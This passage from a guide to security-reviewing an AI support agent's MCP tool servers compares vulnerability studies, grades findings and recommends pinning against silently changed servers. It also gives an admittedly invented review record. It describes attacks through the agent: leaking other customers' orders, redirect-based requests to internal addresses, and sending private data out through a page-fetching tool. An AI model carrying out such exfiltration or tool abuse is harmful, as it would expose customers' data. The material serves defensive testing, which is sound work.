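| Study | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
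|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | Flaws of three kinds, exploited through an agent | 106 flaws |
| Li and Gao | Code of servers in four registries | Servers where a tool's code matched a risky pattern | 833 servers |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Flaws that one person confirmed | 68 flaws |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers that ran successfully | Violations of what a tool's description implies | 253 flaws in 118 servers |
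| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 servers in the public registry | Servers with a severe weakness, adjusted for false alarms | About 7.6% |

Different review methods flag different servers, even in the same set. Ananto and colleagues ran several systems on their 273 servers. ToFu flagged 118, the code scanner CodeQL 95 and Cisco's scanner 46. A review by the model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119, but ToFu flagged only 71 of those.

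VIPER-MCP confirmed a flaw in 11 (4 percent) of the 273 in Ananto and colleagues' collection. It found 106 flaws in Sun and colleagues' much larger collection, equal to about 0.3 percent of the number of repositories. The rates differ partly because Ananto and colleagues had already removed servers that wouldn't run and repositories with fewer than ten GitHub stars, a measure of popularity.

Sometimes the denominator is unclear. Li and Gao report that 4.44 percent of servers in one registry were vulnerable, but they seem to have divided 377 servers by 8,484, which they describe elsewhere as a count of tools.

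The studies are more useful for choosing tests than for estimating risk. For instance, path traversal turned up often enough that it is worth testing every file tool for it thoroughly. None of these rates gives the chance that the shop's tools contain a flaw.

### Combinations and severity

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies flaws that arise when one tool stores data and another later uses it as input. A reviewer who traces each tool separately may stop at the stored data and miss how the other tool uses it.

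For each tool, the reviewer records which conditions of the lethal trifecta it meets and whether it can write something that another tool will read or run. The reviewer then traces how data could move between tools with these properties to find which combinations to test, without comparing every possible group. In the support agent, `track_parcel` returns a parcel's destination town, which is private data, and `fetch_page` can send data out, so the reviewer checks that the host blocks `fetch_page` after a call to `track_parcel`.

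A finding's severity depends on the harm an attacker could do, who could do it, and which other restrictions would still hold. The type of flaw is a poor guide to severity, because command injection inside an empty sandbox may do little harm, while a missing condition in `get_order` could expose all 120,000 orders.

The reviewer also has to rate severity separately from confidence, because a well-proven flaw can still be trivial. Padilla's scanner scores each finding from 0 to 100 by the strength of its evidence. Moderate timing differences score between 40 and 70, and direct proof of code execution scores 85 or above. If the possible harm is great and the evidence weak, the reviewer should design a better test before assigning a grade.

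The shop grades each finding as critical, high, medium or low. Critical and high findings block the release. A medium finding also blocks it unless the person responsible for the data accepts the risk until a fixed date. A low finding can wait, but it needs an owner and a date.

### Retests and pinned versions

To retest a fix, the reviewer repeats the original attack, tries variations on it and looks for the same mistake in similar tools. The reviewer also retests ordinary calls, because someone may be tempted to remove a fix that breaks the tool. The attack then becomes an automated test that runs on every new build.

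A passed review is weak evidence about a server that has since changed. Kraishan examined the version history of MCP's public registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent: the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

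Most silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and Kraishan doesn't claim that any were malicious. The 370 servers that moved their remote address to a different host are more worrying. Most of these moves were probably routine, but clients that had already installed the server received no notice, and a takeover would have looked the same. The figures may also understate the problem, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions or changes to them.

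*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check whether a tool has changed since it was approved. The shop has to check this itself. For software on its own machines, it pins the version, installing only the exact release it reviewed. It also stores a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the files, and refuses to start the server if the files no longer match it. It needs to do the same for the packages the server depends on.

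Pinning a server requires more than its name, because the code behind a name can change. Li and Gao note that the common `npx` command fetches the newest release each time if the configuration specifies "latest". They also found 212 listed servers whose owners had deleted their GitHub accounts, so an attacker could register the account name and publish a new server at the old address. For another 304, the owner had renamed the account and left the old name free. Checking against a stored digest would reveal the substitution in either case.

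The shop can't pin the code on a remote server that someone else runs. The shop's host can store the server's network address and a digest of its tool definitions, and disconnect if either changes. The server's code can still change while the definitions stay the same, so the shop also repeats its direct tests on a schedule and gives the server as few permissions as possible.

Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to follow vulnerability announcements and test updates promptly. The shop starts a new review in any of these cases:

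- A tool's code, definition or dependencies change.
- A credential, database role or network rule changes.
- The agent gets a new tool or data source.
- The model, its instructions or the host changes.
- Someone reports a flaw in a component or an attack on the agent.
- The approval expires.

A repeat review can be smaller than the original. For example, a new model requires repeating the tests run through the agent, but it doesn't affect the results of calling the tools directly.

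### The support agent's review record

Suppose the shop reviews build 214 of the support agent. All the details of this record are invented.

```text
Scope:      build 214, six tools, host rules, chat window,
            staff page for old conversations
Attackers:  a customer; a stranger whose text the agent reads
Excluded:   employees with administrator access
Pinned:     code, packages, tool definitions, model version
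Tests:      1,240 direct calls; 300 attacks through the agent,
            of which 211 reached a tool
```

The reviewer reports four findings:

| Finding | Evidence | Severity | Repair | Retest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `get_order` returns other customers' orders | Test customer A received B's order in a direct call, and in 2 of 20 attempts through the agent | Critical | Add the logged-in customer to the query; use a role that row-level security covers | 200 requests for other customers' orders refused; A's own 3 orders returned | Hold until repaired; now closed |
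| 2. `track_parcel` follows redirects to internal addresses | A stand-in courier site redirected the tool, and the recording program at a private address received the request | Medium | Send requests through the same checked function as `fetch_page` | No request reached the private address; tracking worked for all three couriers | Hold until repaired; now closed |
| 3. `fetch_page` stays available after `track_parcel` returns a customer's town | The host allowed a page request in 10 of 10 conversations | Low | Treat every tool's result as private unless the shop has marked it public | All 10 requests blocked | Closed |
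| 4. A line break in an attachment reference forges a log entry | A direct call added a false line to the log | Low | Encode line breaks before writing to the log | Due in 30 days | Release; the head of engineering accepts the risk until then |

The first finding is critical even though the agent refused 18 of the 20 requests for B's order, because a customer can ask as often as she likes and each success may expose a different person's address. The second is medium because an attacker would first need a courier's website to redirect the tool. The third is low because the host already limits `fetch_page` to URLs that the customer typed or the shop listed, so hardly any data could leave.

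A developer first fixed `track_parcel` by turning off redirects. This stopped the attack but failed the retest because it broke tracking for a courier whose short links redirect to its main site. The second fix checks each redirect instead.

The shop holds back build 214 and releases build 217, which contains the repairs, after the reviewer reruns all the direct tests. The approval lasts three months or until one of the listed changes occurs. It expires on the same day as the permission to keep `fetch_page`, so the head of customer service will have to decide on both together.
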